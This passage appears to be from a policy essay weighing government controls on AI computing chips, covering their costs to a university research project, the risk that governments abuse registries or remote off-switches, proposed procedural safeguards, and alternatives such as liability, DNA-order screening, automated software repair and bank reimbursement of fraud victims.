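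Companies may resist even modest monitoring. In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino. Apple challenged the demand in court, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the hearing, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to help. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar opposition to monitoring on chips. A legislature that wants such monitoring should therefore specify exactly what companies must provide.

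### Slowing science, medicine and ordinary business

Most computing requires no permission, and critics of regulation consider this a major reason digital industries have grown. Sastry and colleagues cite an official estimate that the digital economy makes up about 10 percent of US output. That figure shows how much could be at stake if controls spread widely, but not how much it would cost to check a few large customers. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-center AI chip. The share of businesses affected could still grow, because many companies may in several years cross a threshold that only a few cross today.

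Delay can cost more than paperwork. Suppose a European university reserves 1,000 H100s for four weeks to train a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a price Sastry and colleagues used in a 2024 estimate, the chips cost about $134,000 a day, or $3.8 million in total. If a compliance officer who costs $100 an hour spends a 40-hour week checking the university, the check adds $4,000, about 0.1% of the chip cost. If the chips sit idle for 30 days while officials consider a license, the university or the provider loses about $4 million. Current rental prices may be lower, but the delay would still cost far more than the check.

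Uncertainty adds to these costs. SIA (2024), the chip industry's American trade association, accepts that targeted export controls are necessary, but in comments on the October 2022 controls it complained of "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden". Its members sell the chips and would probably complain about any such rule, but the 2026 rule gives them some support. It came with a 132-page text, according to National Law Review, and law firms disagree about basic duties in it. Katten says that exempt American recipients must file the monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reporting to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

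BIS also put the rule into force before hearing comments. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies usually reserve this shortcut for cases in which waiting would cause harm. There is a good reason for it here, since two months' notice would have given buyers time to stockpile chips. But a university or hospital that finds a mistake in the rule can report it only after the mistake has taken effect. Besides giving existing providers the 90 days, BIS softened the transition by letting shipments already on their way continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale.

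On the day the chip rule took effect, the Treasury Department proposed relaxing a comparable duty for banks. Banks would no longer have to verify the owners of every new account by default, and could concentrate on riskier customers. Cloud providers could also focus their checks this way. A public university with a published research program needs much less investigation than a five-person company that rents 2,000 chips through a reseller.

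### Cutting off opponents

The most serious objection to compute controls is that a government could use them against people it dislikes. An opposition party, a newspaper or a university critical of the government may depend on rented computers, and a government that can order a provider to drop a customer could cut them off without convicting anyone of a crime. If chips had remote off-switches, officials would not need the provider's help, and hackers might also learn to use the switches.

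Few governments have a chip registry or a cluster license to abuse, so the best evidence of abuse comes from other technologies. Tanzania's authorities cut internet access nationwide during the disputed election of October 2025. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. Many European officials still took the case as a warning about depending on American cloud companies.

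American chip controls leave officials considerable discretion. After consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, the commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also impose a license requirement on an individual company by informing it of an unacceptable risk. The rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers. That may be a reasonable concern about a foreign intelligence service, but a government could apply the phrase to its critics if it appeared in a domestic law.

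Defenders of compute controls can reply that governments already have the power to seize servers and disconnect buildings, and that a specific law could restrain them. The law could forbid officials to consider a customer's opinions, and require them to give written reasons and target particular servers instead of a whole site. In an emergency, such as an attack by thousands of AI agents, officials could cut service immediately but would have to justify the decision to a court within a few days or restore service. *Freedman v. Maryland* set similar requirements for film censors, but Anthropic had no comparable protections when it had to suspend two models in June 2026.

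This reply works only where the government obeys its courts. Tanzania's experience suggests that an authoritarian government would use an off-switch whatever the law said, and chips with off-switches would be sold worldwide. Officials can also abuse a registry, but they still have to send someone to the site or pressure the provider, which takes time and creates witnesses. Legislators should therefore demand much stronger evidence of need for remote off-switches than for registration.

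### Testing the safeguards on a university

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. The university with 1,000 H100s is a useful test of them because its project is probably harmless but large enough to attract attention. Running for four weeks at 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and just under the draft treaty's cap on training.

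#### Leaving out small users

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no university laboratory would operate at the scale covered by the customer checks planned under the 2023 executive order. They were right about that order, whose threshold for clusters was about a hundred times the size of this project. But the university's chips have a combined speed of 15.8 million TPP, above the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million. Because the university is European, that rule applies only if it is training the model for a Chinese company. The rule's summary lists exemptions for shopping and video recommendations but none for scientific research.

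A university in Malaysia would be worse off if it wanted to buy the chips. The January 2025 rule would have let it receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but the November rule removed that exemption. Under any country's law, a threshold low enough to cover someone running 3,000 agents on 750 chips will also cover a large scientific project, so exempting small users would not be enough to protect the university.

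Training a model with dangerous biological abilities may also take less computing than the university plans to use. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and the university's chips could perform that many in under three days. The 2023 order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the university would have crossed in the first week.

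#### Protecting privacy

Officials can use billing records to rule out a training run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without seeing any protein sequences, provided the university isn't also renting chips elsewhere. The university will use 672,000 chip-hours. Even at full speed, a run at the threshold takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on H100s with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. Billing records cannot show whether the model could help someone design a toxin. A reviewer has to know what data the university is using to determine that, and a biosafety committee that already handles confidential research is better suited to do this than a cloud provider.

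#### Using controls only for the gravest harms

Governments usually punish people or make them pay after they cause harm. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterward, such as a pandemic. By this test, a university should not need a license to study how ordinary enzymes fold, but a project that trains a model on data about dangerous viruses might. The test limits officials only if the law names the harms. If the law refers only to "risk", officials could demand a license for almost any project.

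#### Reviewing the rules

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. A US program that controls dangerous germs and toxins must review its list at least every two years. Regular review would help future projects because, as chips improve, a threshold measured in H100 equivalents could eventually cover a few racks in a university basement. But a review would come too late for a four-week project that a badly drawn rule had already stopped, so the regulator also needs a quick way to grant individual exceptions.

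#### Due process

Suppose a monitoring program wrongly flags the project in its second week. In the earlier example, only 28 percent of flagged jobs were the kind of training run officials were looking for. The university should receive the reason in writing and keep its chips while it responds, unless officials can show an immediate danger. An appeal that takes six months would come too late to help. The loss would be limited if the project could continue after ten days unless the regulator had ruled against it. Sastry and colleagues also suggest judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, an internal inspector general and public reports. If the reports included the number of false alarms and the average delay, outsiders could work out how much the controls burden legitimate projects.

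### Measures that leave compute alone

These safeguards do not make a cluster rule any better at stopping someone with one server. Sastry and colleagues concede that harms from models that need little computing require other policies. The table compares four such policies.

| Measure | Who has to act | One-server harm it could reduce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies that sell AI products or access | Harm from unsafe models offered commercially | Private copies and free downloads |
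| Duties on deployers | Businesses and public bodies that use AI | Errors and unfair decisions | Criminals |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Attempts to build a pathogen from ordered DNA | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Faster software repair | Software makers and their customers | Break-ins through known flaws | Systems that nobody updates |

Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful about the models they distribute. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product, such as a chatbot based on an open model, can be liable for defects in that software. The directive offers victims little help against an anonymous criminal running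 a private copy of a model. The European Commission abandoned a separate AI liability law in 2025 after member states and companies failed to agree on it.

Duties on deployers, the organizations that use a model, could require a hospital or employer to test the model and have a person review its decisions. These duties address the objection that harm depends on how people use a model, and they apply whether it runs on one server or a thousand. However, a fraudster would ignore them, and governments have found them difficult to introduce. Colorado passed a broad law of this kind in 2024 and postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

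Screening DNA orders works at a later step. Someone who uses an open-weight model to get instructions for making a virus still has to obtain the materials, and the easiest way may be to order DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with known pathogen sequences and check who the customer is without knowing which model the customer used. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA encoding them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested this only on computers and did not make the proteins.

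American policy on screening DNA orders has moved more slowly than the software. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Screening also does not stop a person from making poisons that require no DNA order.

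The most direct defense against hacking is to repair software flaws before attackers can use them. Once a repair is installed, no copy of any model can exploit that flaw. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, tested automated repair in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. But a repair protects only those who install it, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they rarely update.

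Personalized fraud is harder to stop with any of these four measures because the messages don't require a software flaw or special materials. Payment rules are better suited to it. Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, which gives these firms a reason to delay suspicious transfers.

Sastry and colleagues argue that society should use large clusters, which governments can regulate, to prepare defenses against what people can do with small ones. In the earlier example, 93 servers could find a software flaw in about three hours, while a single desktop would take about two years. A software company that rented the servers first could therefore repair the flaw long before a lone attacker with a desktop found it. But its request would look much like an attacker's, since both would ask for hundreds of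 chips to run thousands of agents at short notice. A regulator should approve known defenders in advance, because a 30-day license review could use up most of their head start against an attacker with more than a desktop.
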